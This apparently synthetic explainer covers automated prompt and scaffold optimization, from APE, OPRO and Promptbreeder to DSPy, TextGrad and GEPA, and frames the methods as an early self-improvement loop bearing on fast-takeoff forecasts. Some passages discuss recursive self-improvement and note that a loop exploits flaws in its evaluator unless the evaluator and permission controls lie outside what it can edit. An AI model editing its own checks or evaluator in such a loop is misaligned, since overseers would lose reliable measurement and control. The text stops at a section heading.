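# Automated prompt and scaffold optimization as a cheap self-improvement loop

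## What the loop is and why it matters for takeoff

Automated scaffold optimization methods use a language model to search for better versions of the software around a language model, without changing that model itself. The software includes the instructions the model receives, the tools it can call and the code that connects its steps. Programmers used to tune this software by hand, but since about 2022 researchers have increasingly used models to do it.

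Engineers like these methods because they can raise scores cheaply. People who study AI risk are interested in them because a system that rewrites part of itself, measures the result and tries again is a small working example of the process that, in some forecasts, takes AI from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Writers on the subject call that transition takeoff, and they call it fast if it takes days or months instead of decades. The speed of takeoff could depend heavily on whether the gains from such a loop build on one another or run out.

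### The model and what surrounds it

A language model is a mathematical function whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model predicts text well, which takes months and many specialized chips for a leading model. Running the finished model, called inference, costs far less and does not change the weights. A frozen model is one whose weights stay fixed during the optimization, so the only way to change its behaviour is to change its input or how its output is processed.

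A coding agent might be asked to fix code that misreads dates. Its model can only take in and produce text, so a surrounding program has to open files and run commands for it. The program first assembles a prompt, the text the model receives, from standing instructions, the user's request and a list of available commands. The model outputs a command to search the code for the word "date", and the program runs the search and adds the result to the next prompt. Later commands open a file, edit four lines and run the tests. The program also trims old output when the text grows too long, saves notes to disk, and stops when the model signals that the job is finished or reaches a limit on steps.

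The scaffold is everything in that story except the model: the prompts, tools, memory and control code. Most papers of 2026 call it a harness, and *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) treats the two words as synonyms. Raschka writes in *Components of A Coding Agent* that in many applications the surrounding system contributes as much to the result as the model does. That would help explain why Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, feel more capable than the same models in a plain chat window. *Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) cites a sixfold performance gap on a single benchmark between scaffolds around the same model.

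Suppose the agent keeps declaring success without running the tests. Its developer could retrain the model. The developer could also add a sentence to the prompt, or change the control code so that it runs the tests and keeps the agent working until they all pass. Either edit takes minutes, and another model can write it.

### One round of the loop

Some notation helps. Let M be the frozen model that does the tasks, in the role of executor, and let H be the scaffold around it. A rollout is one complete attempt by M, working inside H, at one task. A scoring rule turns each rollout into a number r, for instance 1 if the program passes its tests and 0 if it fails. The score of a scaffold is the average over n tasks:

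S(H) = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₙ) / n

The goal is the scaffold H* with the highest expected score while M stays fixed. Lee and colleagues set the problem up this way, and so do Kim, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *Elicitation or Expansion?*. Since nobody can write down a formula for how an edit to a scaffold changes S(H), the only option is to try edits and see. A round goes like this:

1. A proposer P, the model or agent that writes the changes, reads a record D of earlier scaffolds, their scores and their traces. A trace is the full log of a rollout, with its prompts, tool calls and outputs.
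2. P writes one or more new candidate scaffolds.
3. The evaluator discards candidates that do not run and tries the others on a fixed collection of tasks, the search set, to get S(H) for each.
4. The new code, scores and traces go into D, and the next round begins.

When the budget runs out, the loop keeps the candidate with the highest S(H). If something besides accuracy matters, such as the amount of text the model has to process, Lee and colleagues keep every scaffold that no other candidate beats on both measures.

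Methods differ mainly in what information the proposer receives and how freely it may edit the scaffold. A score shows only that 40 of 100 tasks failed, while the traces may show that 25 of those 40 hit the step limit, which suggests a fix. Lee and colleagues estimate that earlier optimizers worked with between 100 and 30,000 tokens (words or word fragments) of context per step, whereas evaluating one candidate in their system can produce up to 10 million. No model can take in that much at once, so their proposer is a coding agent that searches the record as it would any folder of files. It may rewrite the whole scaffold. *MoMHa* (2026), which tunes scaffolds for accuracy, safety and token use together, limits the proposer to one structural change per round, chosen from a fixed menu.

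In the selection step that *HERO* (2026) describes, a candidate replaces the starting scaffold only if it scores higher, so the recorded score can never fall. But part of any high score is luck. If sixty equally good scaffolds each have an even chance of solving each of 100 tasks, their true score is 50, yet the best of the sixty will typically score 61 or 62. A loop that picked that scaffold would report a gain of more than ten points without any real improvement.

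The final choice therefore has to be tested on held-out tasks that the loop never uses. Lee and colleagues did this for mathematics, searching on 250 olympiad-level problems and testing on 200 others. For TerminalBench-2, a benchmark of 89 long command-line tasks, they searched and reported results on the same 89 because they considered the set too small and expensive to split. They checked the resulting code for task-specific tricks by hand and with automated text search. Those checks can catch a memorized answer but not a high score that came from chance.

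### What a round costs

None of this needs a training run or new chips. A search by Lee and colleagues typically tries about 60 scaffolds over 20 rounds and finishes in a few hours. Mistakes are also easy to undo, because restoring the old scaffold means restoring a file. Ren and colleagues describe scaffold updates as faster and easier to reverse, and weight updates as slower but able to consolidate what the system has learned across many tasks. Much of the research called self-improvement is about updating weights. For example, the survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) deals mostly with models that produce and select their own training data.

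Rollouts account for most of the cost. The mathematics search produced 109 candidates, which required roughly 27,000 rollouts at one attempt per problem, not counting the proposer's own reading and writing. Lee and colleagues name evaluation as the main computational bottleneck. This bottleneck gets worse as tasks get longer. If a task takes an agent a day, testing a scaffold on it also takes a day, however quickly the proposer wrote the scaffold. Running rollouts in parallel shortens each round, but the next round still has to wait for the results.

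The loop also needs a scoring signal, which more money may not provide. EURISKO, a program that Douglas Lenat built around 1980, could rewrite the rules of thumb it used to solve problems, which makes it a distant ancestor of today's loops. Ren and colleagues repeat an old criticism that its success depended heavily on its user, who interpreted the output and pruned the unproductive rules by hand. A test suite can now do that pruning for code, but there is no equivalent for a research plan or a legal strategy, so S(H) is only as good as the judge used instead.

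### From Good to Weng

The statistician I. J. Good described the idea behind this loop decades before language models existed. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design a better one, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow.

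The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had used the phrase "recursive self-improvement" for some years before he made it the title of a blog post on 1 December 2008. Yudkowsky argued that people have greatly improved their knowledge and tools while the brain that does the improving has stayed much the same, whereas an AI could rewrite the machinery that produces its improvements. According to a later summary of *Recursive Self-Improvement* on the forum LessWrong, he concluded that a capable process turned on itself should either flatline or "FOOM" (improve extremely fast), and is very unlikely to progress at anything near a human pace.

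The post was part of a long debate with the economist Robin Hanson, later published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). Hanson cited the team Douglas Engelbart led in the 1960s, which planned to build computer tools that would help it build better computer tools. The team produced the mouse and working hypertext but did not become radically productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson argued that this was because most tools need thousands of small insights from a large community as well as a few big ones. The case is directly relevant to scaffolds, which are also tools, although Engelbart's loop relied on human engineers working at human speed.

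People now use the term "recursive self-improvement" so loosely that it conveys little. Researchers at METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier AI systems, found that some writers apply it to any feedback from a model's abilities to better models, while others reserve it for growth that is faster than exponential or fully autonomous. The researchers avoid it as a technical term and instead ask how strong the feedback is and whether the acceleration sustains itself. In its plain sense, the term means that a system improves the machinery that produces its own improvements, at any speed.

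Most ways of making AI more capable depend on something slow, such as a new chip factory, a new power station or a training run of several months. Scaffold optimization needs only software and inference, so it is an obvious place to look for an early form of takeoff. If a system with fixed weights could set off an accelerating chain of improvements, no physical constraint would slow it for long, and a university group renting access to a model could observe it. A negative result would be weaker evidence than a positive one, because it would leave open what happens when the improvements also feed into training the next model.

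In *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* (July 2026), the AI researcher Lilian Weng argues that self-improvement in the near term is likely to begin with prompt and scaffold optimization rather than with a model directly rewriting its own weights. The essay traces a progression in what researchers optimize, from the wording of instructions to structured context, then workflows, then the scaffold's code and finally the optimizer's code. Weng expects mature scaffolds to let models do research on better models, which will then need simpler scaffolds. Many scaffold improvements may eventually be built into the model, much as instruction training made many manual prompt tricks less important.

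Weng offers this as a prediction from engineering practice. If the next model absorbs the tricks, a scaffold gain may partly just bring forward what that model would have done anyway, which weakens the case for compounding through scaffolds alone. The larger effect would then have to come through the research that scaffolds make possible, so it would again depend on training runs and their delays. Weng also wants the evaluator and the permission controls kept outside whatever the loop can edit, because a loop optimizes the signal it gets, including the flaws in that signal.

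### Three patterns of gain

Write S₀ for the score of the starting scaffold and Sₜ for the best score after t rounds. The gain in round t is then Sₜ − Sₜ₋₁. Three invented runs show how differently the gains can arrive:

| Pattern | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-time rise | 40 | 52 | 54 | 54 | 54 |
| Steady climb | 40 | 43 | 46 | 49 | 52 |
| Compounding | 40 | 41 | 43 | 47 | 55 |

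In the top row, the loop finds the obvious repairs immediately and then saturates, meaning its gains shrink toward zero. In the middle row, the score rises by three points every round. In the bottom row, the gain doubles each round. If a paper reported only the scores before and after, the three loops would look almost the same, ending at 54, 52 and 55, but their scores would probably differ widely after a fifth round.

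Only the bottom row could be compounding, where earlier gains make later ones larger or faster because the improver itself has improved. LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement* page draws the same distinction between a linear succession of improvements and an improvement in the ability to improve. The remaining problems usually get harder as the easy ones are solved, so each step yields more than the last only if the improver gets better by enough to make up for the added difficulty. The page's claim that each step will yield exponentially more than the last therefore doesn't follow from this distinction alone.

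A rising curve doesn't prove compounding either. Gains can grow because someone switched to a stronger proposer halfway through or ran more rollouts per round. A fixed benchmark can also hide compounding, because pass rates cannot exceed 100% and so must level off even if the improver is getting better rapidly. Its progress might instead show up as fewer rollouts for the same gain, or as faster progress on new tasks.

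A simpler obstacle lies in the loop's design. For the loop to be recursive, its edits have to change the proposer P. P is also a model inside a scaffold, but the basic version of the loop never edits that scaffold. A better H makes M better at olympiad problems or command-line tasks, but it doesn't make P better at writing scaffolds. P does get a longer record to work from, which may help for a while. Lee and colleagues point out that their method can improve automatically as coding agents become more capable, but that improvement comes from outside the loop, with each new release.

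Even then, M stays frozen, so the loop's ceiling is the best score M could reach under any scaffold the loop can build. Nobody knows how to calculate this ceiling. A chart of scores by round doesn't show why a run has plateaued. M may have reached the ceiling, the proposer may have stopped finding improvements well below it, or the search set may be too small to distinguish a real two-point gain from noise.

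## Searching for better instructions for a single prompt

The smallest scaffold a loop can work on is a single instruction that accompanies every question. In the notation above, H is then one string of text, and S(H) is the share of questions the executor gets right with that instruction. Between November 2022 and September 2023, researchers published five methods for searching over such strings that later work still builds on. The models they used are long obsolete, so the scores are now only of historical interest. But because the scaffold contains so little, it is fairly easy to see where the gains came from and when they stopped.

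### Guessing the instruction from examples

Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE) in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. APE has a model infer an instruction from example inputs and answers. If the task is forming plurals, the proposer is given five pairs such as "cat" and "cats" and writes an instruction that could have produced them. It does this about 50 times. The executor tries every candidate on a small random part of the search set. The program then drops the low scorers, tests the rest on more examples, and keeps the best one, so bad candidates are tested on only a few questions.

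With InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions, APE matched or beat human-written instructions on all 24 tasks in a collection of simple language exercises. Its average over the middle half of the scores was 0.810, compared with 0.749 for the human instructions. APE also matched or beat the default human prompt on 17 of 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a more varied collection.

Zhou and colleagues also tried a loop in which the proposer writes variants of the best candidates and the scoring is repeated. The pool as a whole improved for about three rounds and then leveled off, but the best single instruction tended to stay the same. They left iteration out of the default method.

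On arithmetic, APE's automatic search added much less than people had already gained by hand. Earlier researchers had tried at least nine phrases, and the best, "Let's think step by step.", raised InstructGPT's score on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems, from 10.4% to 40.7% when placed at the start of the answer. APE found a longer sentence with much the same meaning that scored 43.0%, about two points higher.

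### Criticizing the prompt

APE's proposer never sees what went wrong. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, built their method, ProTeGi, around the errors. They borrowed the word "gradient" from neural-network training, where it means the direction in which to change each weight. In ProTeGi the gradient is a short written criticism of the prompt. One step goes like this:

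1. The executor answers 64 questions with the current prompt, and the program sorts the mistakes into groups of four.
2. For each group, the proposer writes four reasons why the prompt could have led to these mistakes.
3. For each reason, the proposer rewrites the prompt to fix the problem, then writes two paraphrases of the new version.
4. The program tests up to eight successors of each prompt and carries the best four prompts into the next step.

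Carrying four prompts forward instead of one is called beam search, and it protects the run against an edit that looks good and leads nowhere. The testing in step 4 is a bandit problem, so called because it resembles choosing among slot machines with unknown payouts. At each turn the program tests the prompt p with the highest value of

Q(p) + c √(log t / n(p))

where Q(p) is the estimated score of the prompt so far, n(p) is the number of questions already spent on it, t is the number of turns and c is a constant. The square root is large for a prompt with few tests, so every candidate gets a chance, but most of the questions go to candidates that are doing well. At 50 questions per prompt, this rule reached 0.85 on one task, where spreading the questions evenly reached 0.77.

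The proposer's criticisms were sometimes sensible. One prompt was simply the question of whether a text was hate speech, and it led to a false alarm on a sarcastic comment. The proposer attributed the error to an assumption in the prompt that hate speech is always explicit. The new question was about language that targets a group for its religion, gender or other characteristics. But on another task, detecting attempts to make an AI system break its rules, one of the errors happened to involve a question about child grooming, and the proposer rewrote the prompt to detect messages about grooming instead.

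Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi with gpt-3.5-turbo on four yes-or-no detection tasks: jailbreak attempts, hate speech, false statements and Arabic sarcasm. It improved on the starting prompts by 15.3% on average, partly because engineers had written those prompts in one quick pass and they were weak. It beat undirected paraphrasing in the style of APE by only 3.9%. Performance on all four tasks peaked at around the third of six steps, after which the prompts began to overfit the search set or got stuck.

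### One OPRO run, step by step

Optimization by PROmpting (OPRO), introduced in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the proposer earlier instructions and their scores instead of a criticism. The proposer's prompt contains the 20 best instructions so far, sorted from worst to best with their scores, and three sample questions. At each step, the program requests a higher-scoring instruction eight times, scores the results and updates the list.

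In the main example, the executor was PaLM 2-L, a Google model trained to continue text but not to follow instructions. The proposer was an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The search set was a fixed sample of about 260 GSM8K questions.

| Step | Best instruction at that point | Search-set score | Gain since previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Let's solve the problem | 60.5 | |
| 2 | Let's think carefully about the problem and solve it together. | 63.2 | 2.7 |
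| 4 | Let's break it down! | 71.3 | 8.1 |
| 5 | Let's calculate our way to the solution! | 73.9 | 2.6 |
| 6 | Let's do the math! | 78.2 | 4.3 |
| 107 | Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step. | 80.2 | 2.0 |

The best score rose 17.7 points in the first six steps, which produced at most 48 new instructions, but only two points in the next hundred steps, which produced about 800 more. The average score of each batch rose for longer, because the proposer kept writing variations on the good instructions while the poor ones dropped off the list.

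A two-point difference on 260 questions could easily be luck. But on the 1,319 held-out questions, the instructions from steps 6 and 107 scored 76.3 and 80.2, so the second part of the run probably did find a real improvement, though it took about 17 times as many steps as the first. The 80.2 is slightly inflated because Yang and colleagues reported the instruction with the highest test score for each pair of models.

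Iteration helped here, unlike in APE. When the proposer wrote 50 instructions at once, without getting any scores for new attempts, none of them beat the starting instruction. Hiding the scores from the proposer in the normal loop also made the results worse.

Still, it is hard to say what the proposer was learning about the task. On the held-out questions, "Let's think step by step." scored 71.8 and "Let's solve the problem together." scored 60.5. An instruction that combined the two, "Let's work together to solve this problem step by step.", scored 49.4, lower than either, which no theory of good teaching would predict. A search over wording exploits quirks of one model, and some of its gains will also come from quirks of the search set. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 23 difficult reasoning tasks, search-set scores were often 5 to 20 points above test scores, although the prompts still beat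 human-written ones on most tasks.

### Evolving the prompts, and the prompts that change them

*EvoPrompt* (2023) replaces the ranked list with a population of prompts. In its genetic version, the model combines two parent prompts and then alters the result. In its differential-evolution version, the model identifies the differences between two prompts and uses them to produce a new one. With GPT-3.5 on 22 of the BIG-Bench Hard tasks, differential evolution improved on a standard step-by-step prompt by as much as 25%, but by only 3.5% on average. The genetic version averaged 2.5%. Yang and colleagues, who had developed a competing method, found that both versions lowered the score on GSM8K when they started from generic instructions. They attributed this to the lack of sample questions in the text that tells the model how to mutate a prompt.

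That text is fixed in EvoPrompt, and OPRO's request for a better instruction is fixed too. Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2023), in *Promptbreeder*, let it evolve. Promptbreeder has 50 units, each with two task-prompts, which the executor uses one after the other, and one mutation-prompt, which says how to change them. An example of a mutation-prompt is "Make a variant of the prompt." Write p for a task-prompt, m for a mutation-prompt and h for a "hyper-mutation" prompt. Then

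p′ = LLM(m + p)

m′ = LLM(h + m)

where the plus sign joins two texts and LLM is the model's reply. The first line makes a new task-prompt. The second makes a new way of making task-prompts, with h fixed as "Please summarize and improve the following instruction:".

The program repeatedly picks two units, scores each on 100 random training questions, and overwrites the loser with a mutated copy of the winner. It chooses one of nine kinds of mutation at random, two of which change the mutation-prompt. The program immediately applies a new mutation-prompt to its own unit's task-prompts. It doesn't score the mutation-prompt directly, and the mutation-prompt survives only if that unit keeps winning. In a typical run of 20 to 30 generations, the executor answers about 100,000 to 150,000 questions.

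With PaLM 2-L, Promptbreeder reached 83.9% on GSM8K, compared with 80.2% for OPRO. Promptbreeder's best prompt was little more than the word "SOLUTION". On ETHOS, a hate-speech benchmark, two long evolved prompts scored 89%, while a simple hand-written one scored 80%.

How much of this came from the second level? Fernando and colleagues removed parts of the system to find out. The most informative test used ETHOS with a deliberately useless task description, "Solve the Problem". They took out three components together and then restored them in turn:

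| Version | ETHOS score |
|---|---|
| Without the three components | 68.7 |
| Mutation of mutation-prompts restored | 70.4 |
| Varied initial mutation-prompts restored | 73.7 |
| Varied initial task-prompts restored (full system) | 81.6 |

Evolving the mutation-prompts accounts for 1.7 of the 12.9 points. Most of the rest came from starting with a diverse set of task-prompts, which involves no recursion. The 1.7 is rough, because these are single figures without error ranges and the order in which components were restored may matter. Removing the operator that infers a prompt from correct worked answers, which is essentially APE's idea, caused the largest loss of any single component, lowering the score to 64.6.

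Fernando and colleagues ran a second set of ablations on the mathematics benchmarks and ETHOS, with ten units instead of 50. Removing mutation of the mutation-prompts hurt performance in most cases. However, they measured how often the reduced system scored higher than the full one at the same stage, which doesn't show the size of the loss or test for compounding. If the improver were getting better, mutations late in the run should succeed more often than early ones, after adjusting for good prompts being harder to improve.

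Promptbreeder is still an early example of recursive self-improvement in the plain sense of the term, though a shallow one. It cannot change its hyper-mutation prompt, its tournament or its nine kinds of mutation, whereas some later agents can also edit the improver's code.

### Why wording came to matter less

A model like PaLM 2-L continues whatever text it receives. If the text looks like the start of a worked solution, the model writes one, and otherwise it may just produce a number. A few words in the prompt can therefore determine whether it reasons at all. The same words have much less effect on a model trained to reason by default.

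OPRO's results show the difference. PaLM 2-L scored 34.0 on GSM8K with no instruction and 80.2 with the best one, a range of 46 points. For text-bison, an instruction-tuned model, the range was 12 points, from 56.8 to 68.5. Text-bison still had plenty of room to improve, so a lack of hard questions can't explain its smaller gain. The two models also differ in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

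*PRIME* (2026) reports a similar pattern across model sizes. One structured prompt for algorithmic problems raised average accuracy from 37.4% to 90.0%, with the largest relative gains in the smallest models. The suggested reason is that larger models already learned the reasoning steps in training. Relative gains exaggerate the difference between small and large models, because a 10-point gain doubles a score of 10% but raises a score of 80% by only an eighth. Still, the explanation fits the earlier results.

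The gains also don't transfer reliably between models. The sentence APE found for InstructGPT beat "Let's think step by step." on that model, but on PaLM 2-L it scored 58.8 and the older phrase scored 71.8. *APO-DD* (2026), which optimizes prompts for sorting interleaved chat messages into separate conversations, found that some prompts that helped Qwen3.5-9B made Gemma-4-12B perform worse than it did with the original prompt. If a new model can undo the gain, the search has to start again with each release, and improvements in wording can't build up the way improvements in ordinary software do.

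### What is left in 2026

Prompt search still produces gains where a model has room to improve. *GFlowPO* (2026) tested GPT-4.1 on six BIG-Bench Hard tasks, chosen because the model was not already near-perfect on them. Hand-written prompts averaged 71.2, GEPA (a 2025 optimizer that learns from written feedback) reached 76.8, and GFlowPO reached 77.5. In *Explore More, Validate Less*, Zhou and Cheng (2026) report gains of up to 11.22 points on two models with eight or nine billion weights. They let many revised prompts accumulate after checking each on a few questions, and fully test only 20 out of 100.

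Wang, Si and colleagues (2026), in *APEX*, compared their method with ProTeGi and GEPA on two models much newer than gpt-3.5-turbo, which the original ProTeGi tests used. They allowed each search 5,000 scored answers and averaged the results over three benchmarks, for instruction-following, factual recall and faithfulness to a source text.

| Executor | Initial prompt | ProTeGi | GEPA | APEX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
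| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 49.3 | 53.6 | 54.5 | 60.5 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 41.2 | 45.2 | 45.1 | 48.0 |

ProTeGi gains about four points on both models. APEX does better by concentrating on questions that recent prompts sometimes get right and sometimes get wrong. Questions that every prompt passes or every prompt fails don't help choose between prompts, and scoring often accounts for more than 90% of the cost. The gains behind these averages vary a lot. For example, GEPA raised Gemma's faithfulness score by 11 points but left its factual recall unchanged at 9.4.

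Other studies found that some searches made performance worse. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) covers 141 runs on eight models, which cost about $800 in total. Most models solved more chess puzzles with at least one optimizer, but the best optimizer differed from model to model, and some combinations of model and optimizer did worse than no optimization. Each combination had three runs, which makes about 47 comparisons. The results were not corrected for multiple comparisons, so about two would look significant by chance alone.

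*Influence of Prompt Engineering on Small Language Models for Guarded Query Routing* (2026) tested GEPA on sending each query to the right category and rejecting those that fit none. GEPA raised Qwen3.5 9B from 94.55 to 95.58, slightly less than the 95.74 from just adding solved examples to the prompt. It lowered the much smaller Qwen3.5 0.8B from 60.35 to 48.92. So the rule that weak models gain most has a limit, perhaps because a very small model can't follow the longer instructions that searches tend to produce. *Why Prompt Optimization Works, and Why It Sometimes Doesn't* (2026) offers some support for this explanation. Across several optimizers, edits that made a prompt more complex correlated with lower scores on mathematics and on questions that combine several facts, while step-by-step edits correlated with higher scores on logical tasks. These results don't come from experiments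 on single edits, so they don't show that the edits caused the changes.

### When the search has nothing to follow

Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) offer the best explanation so far for complete failures in *p1*. They optimized the system prompt, the standing instruction that precedes every question, for a small model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct. On IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, GEPA raised the score from 35.03 to 39.12. On problems from the AIME mathematics competition, the score went from 47.03 to 46.87. Their own optimizer, which trains the proposer by reinforcement learning while the executor stays frozen, also made no real progress when it used all 30 AIME problems from 2024.

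Take one problem and N candidate prompts. Under prompt n the executor solves the problem with probability aₙ, which the loop estimates from R answers. Each answer is right or wrong, so the estimate has variance aₙ(1 − aₙ)/R, like repeated tosses of a biased coin. On average, the variance across the prompts' measured scores is

[(N − 1)/N²] Σ aₙ(1 − aₙ)/R + (1/N) Σ (aₙ − ā)²

where ā is the average of the aₙ. The expression before the plus sign is noise, from the luck of individual answers. The expression after it is the real difference between prompts, which is all that a search can use. On IFBench the real differences were larger than the noise, and on AIME they were smaller. With 30 problems and one answer to each, the standard error of a score can be as high as nine points, which would bury most differences in wording.

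Testing prompts on more problems reduces the noise, but it can also shrink the real difference between them. Suppose prompt A solves one problem 80% of the time and another 40% of the time, while prompt B does the reverse. Each problem alone shows a gap of 40 points, but the average over both shows none. Gao and colleagues found that this happens much more on AIME, where different prompts work best on different problems, than on IFBench, where a good prompt tends to help across problems.

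They therefore looked for the pair of AIME problems on which the prompts' scores differed most and trained on those two alone. The resulting prompt scored 54.01 on the 2025 competition, seven points above the baseline, and 62.24 on the 2026 competition, up from 54.38. It also helped a larger model from the same family. But the results depended heavily on the choice of problems. Another high-variance pair reached only 50.10 on the 2025 problems, and training on a single problem lowered the score to 44.95 in one case. On the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the best pair raised the score by little more than one point. The method also takes more compute than an ordinary prompt search, since it updates the proposer's weights and had up to three days on four high-end chips.

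The successful prompt tells the model to think aloud like a person, skip no steps, and write down its doubts and dead ends. It is much longer than "Let's think step by step." but does something close to what that phrase did for InstructGPT in 2022.

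## Optimizing multi-step pipelines from written feedback

Many applications split a job across several model calls, each with its own prompt. A standard benchmark for these pipelines is HotpotQA, whose questions need facts from two Wikipedia articles. One common pipeline searches Wikipedia with the original question and has the model summarize what it finds. The model then writes a second query for whatever is missing, summarizes those results and answers. The pipeline has four prompts, but only the final answer is scored, as 1 or 0.

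A score of 0 could mean that the second query missed the right article, a summary dropped the key fact, or the last call wrote a full sentence when the expected answer was one word. The score is the same in each case, so the optimizer has to work out which prompt to change. This is the credit assignment problem, which doesn't arise in single-prompt methods. Trying every combination is impractical, because 18 possible instructions and 18 possible sets of worked examples for each of four prompts give 18⁸ combinations, or about 11 billion.

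### DSPy and examples from successful runs

*DSPy* (Khattab, Singhvi and colleagues, 2023) lets programmers build a pipeline without writing its prompts. The programmer declares each step's inputs and outputs, such as "context, question -> search_query", and connects the steps with ordinary Python code. A compiler then fills in the prompts. The compiler needs a scoring rule and some training questions, but people have to label only the final answers.

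The basic compiler runs the unoptimized pipeline on the training questions and, when the final answer is correct, saves each step's input and output as a worked example. Then it tries random selections of these examples in the prompts and keeps the selection that scores best. This is a crude form of credit assignment, because it treats every step of a successful run as good. A pipeline can reach the right answer despite a useless summary, which may then become an example for later runs.

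Even the crude version raised the two-search HotpotQA pipeline's score on held-out questions with GPT-3.5, from 31.2 with randomly chosen examples to 39.6 with compiled ones. On GSM8K, examples that the model had generated itself scored 72.9, about the same as the 72.4 for human-written reasoning.

A compiled program can also produce the examples for a second round of compiling. For a bare one-step program on GSM8K, the first round raised the development score from 24.0 to 44.0, and the second raised it to 64.7. Khattab and colleagues found that the new examples had led the model to reason inside the answer field before giving a number. A program with an explicit reasoning step started at 50.0 and reached 80.3 after one round. Much of the two-round gain probably came from reasoning before answering, which a programmer can add more quickly by changing one word of the code. The second gain,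 though as large as the first, is therefore weaker evidence of compounding than it appears.

### MIPRO's statistical model

Opsahl-Ong, Ryan and colleagues (2024), in *Optimizing Instructions and Demonstrations for Multi-Stage Language Model Programs*, search over instructions and examples together. In their method, MIPRO, the proposer first writes several instructions for each step, using summaries of the data and of the pipeline's code. The search for the best combination then goes like this:

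1. The program picks one instruction and one set of examples for every step.
2. It runs that pipeline on a small random batch from the search set.
3. It uses the score to update a surrogate, a statistical model that predicts which untried combinations will do well.
4. The surrogate guides the next pick. Every so often, the program tests the leading combinations on the whole search set.

The surrogate divides past trials into a better group and a worse group. It estimates the probability of a choice x in each group, l(x) in the better one and g(x) in the worse one, and the search favors choices with a high l(x)/g(x). The search can favor an instruction for writing queries if it appears often in high-scoring pipelines, even though the queries themselves are never scored. Opsahl-Ong and colleagues also tried changing one step at a time, which took longer and worked no better. A better query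 may not help until the answering step improves too.

With Llama-3-8B as executor, MIPRO was the best method on five of seven tasks. On HotpotQA, nearly all of the gain came from the examples. The score rose from 36.1 to 46.2 with examples alone and to 46.4 with examples and instructions together, while the best method that changed only instructions reached 39.3. Instructions mattered more when a task had rules that a few examples couldn't show. In a version of HotpotQA that required different answer formats for people, places and dates, examples alone reached 10.4, instructions alone 14.6, and both together 23.3.

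MIPRO can only choose among the instructions it wrote at the start. If they all share a fault, more trials won't remove it.

### TextGrad's backward pass

In neural-network training, an algorithm called backpropagation starts from the error at the output and works backwards to find how each weight contributed. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, do something similar with written criticism. Take a prompt p that produces an answer y, and let e be an evaluation of the answer. Then

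c(y) = LLM(y, e)

c(p) = LLM(p, y, c(y))

p′ = LLM(p, c(p))

Here c(y) is a criticism of the answer, c(p) is a criticism of the prompt based on c(y), and p′ is the rewritten prompt. In a longer pipeline, the criticism of each step's output is used to criticize the step before it. If several later steps use the same text, it receives criticism from all of them. One backward pass takes at most one extra model call for each connection in the pipeline.

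TextGrad raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 72.9% to 81.1% in 12 rounds of three questions each, with GPT-4o as the critic. DSPy's examples also gave 81.1%, and combining them with TextGrad's instruction gave 82.1%, so the two gains overlapped almost completely. But Yuksekgonul and colleagues optimized a single prompt in each of their prompt experiments, so the results are a poor test of credit assignment, or working out which step in a pipeline caused an error.

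A written criticism is a guess, unlike the exact gradients that backpropagation computes, and its errors can carry back to every earlier step. *TextualVerifier* (2025) adds a check in which a model breaks the reasoning into steps, writes alternatives and takes a majority vote. Applying this check to the initial evaluation raised accuracy from 68.2% to 70.4% and took an average of 5.9 model calls.

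### How GEPA works

Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, combine written criticism with a pool of competing pipelines. Each candidate in the pool is a complete set of prompts, one per step. The search set has two parts. The proposer may read traces from the feedback tasks, while the validation tasks only serve to compare candidates. After scoring the starting pipeline on the validation tasks, GEPA repeats the following:

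1. Select a candidate from the pool by the rule described below.
2. Choose one of its steps, taking the steps in rotation.
3. Run the candidate on three feedback tasks, and record the traces, the scores and any written feedback from the evaluator.
4. Give the proposer this record and the step's current prompt. The proposer works out what went right or wrong and writes a new prompt for that step.
5. Run the changed pipeline on the same three tasks, and discard it if the score hasn't improved.
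6. Otherwise, score it on all the validation tasks and add it to the pool.

When the rollouts run out, GEPA returns the candidate with the highest average validation score.

The evaluator's feedback is often specific. For HotpotQA, it names the articles the pipeline still has to find at each stage, and for IFBench, it lists the constraints the answer broke. The resulting prompts can be detailed too. In the HotpotQA pipeline, the starting prompt for the second search query was one line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version explains that the first search often covers only one of the things the question depends on, so the second query should target the missing one. For example, if the summary describes a small parish and the question is about the population of the wider region, the query should name the region.

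The selection rule keeps every candidate that is best at something. Suppose three candidates have these results on four validation tasks:

| Candidate | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |

B does at least as well as A on every task and better on one, so GEPA no longer selects A. The remaining candidates form a Pareto set, meaning that none of them matches or beats another on every task. B leads on three tasks and C on one, so GEPA picks B three quarters of the time and C one quarter. A greedy search would always pick B and ignore whatever makes C better on task 4.

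With Qwen3 8B, GEPA's selection rule raised the average score on four benchmarks by 12.4 points, compared with 6.1 for always picking the best candidate and 5.1 for a beam of four. An optional merge step, which combines two candidates that improved different prompts, is less dependable. It added about one point with GPT-4.1 mini but lowered the score by more than two with Qwen3 8B.

### The comparison with reinforcement learning

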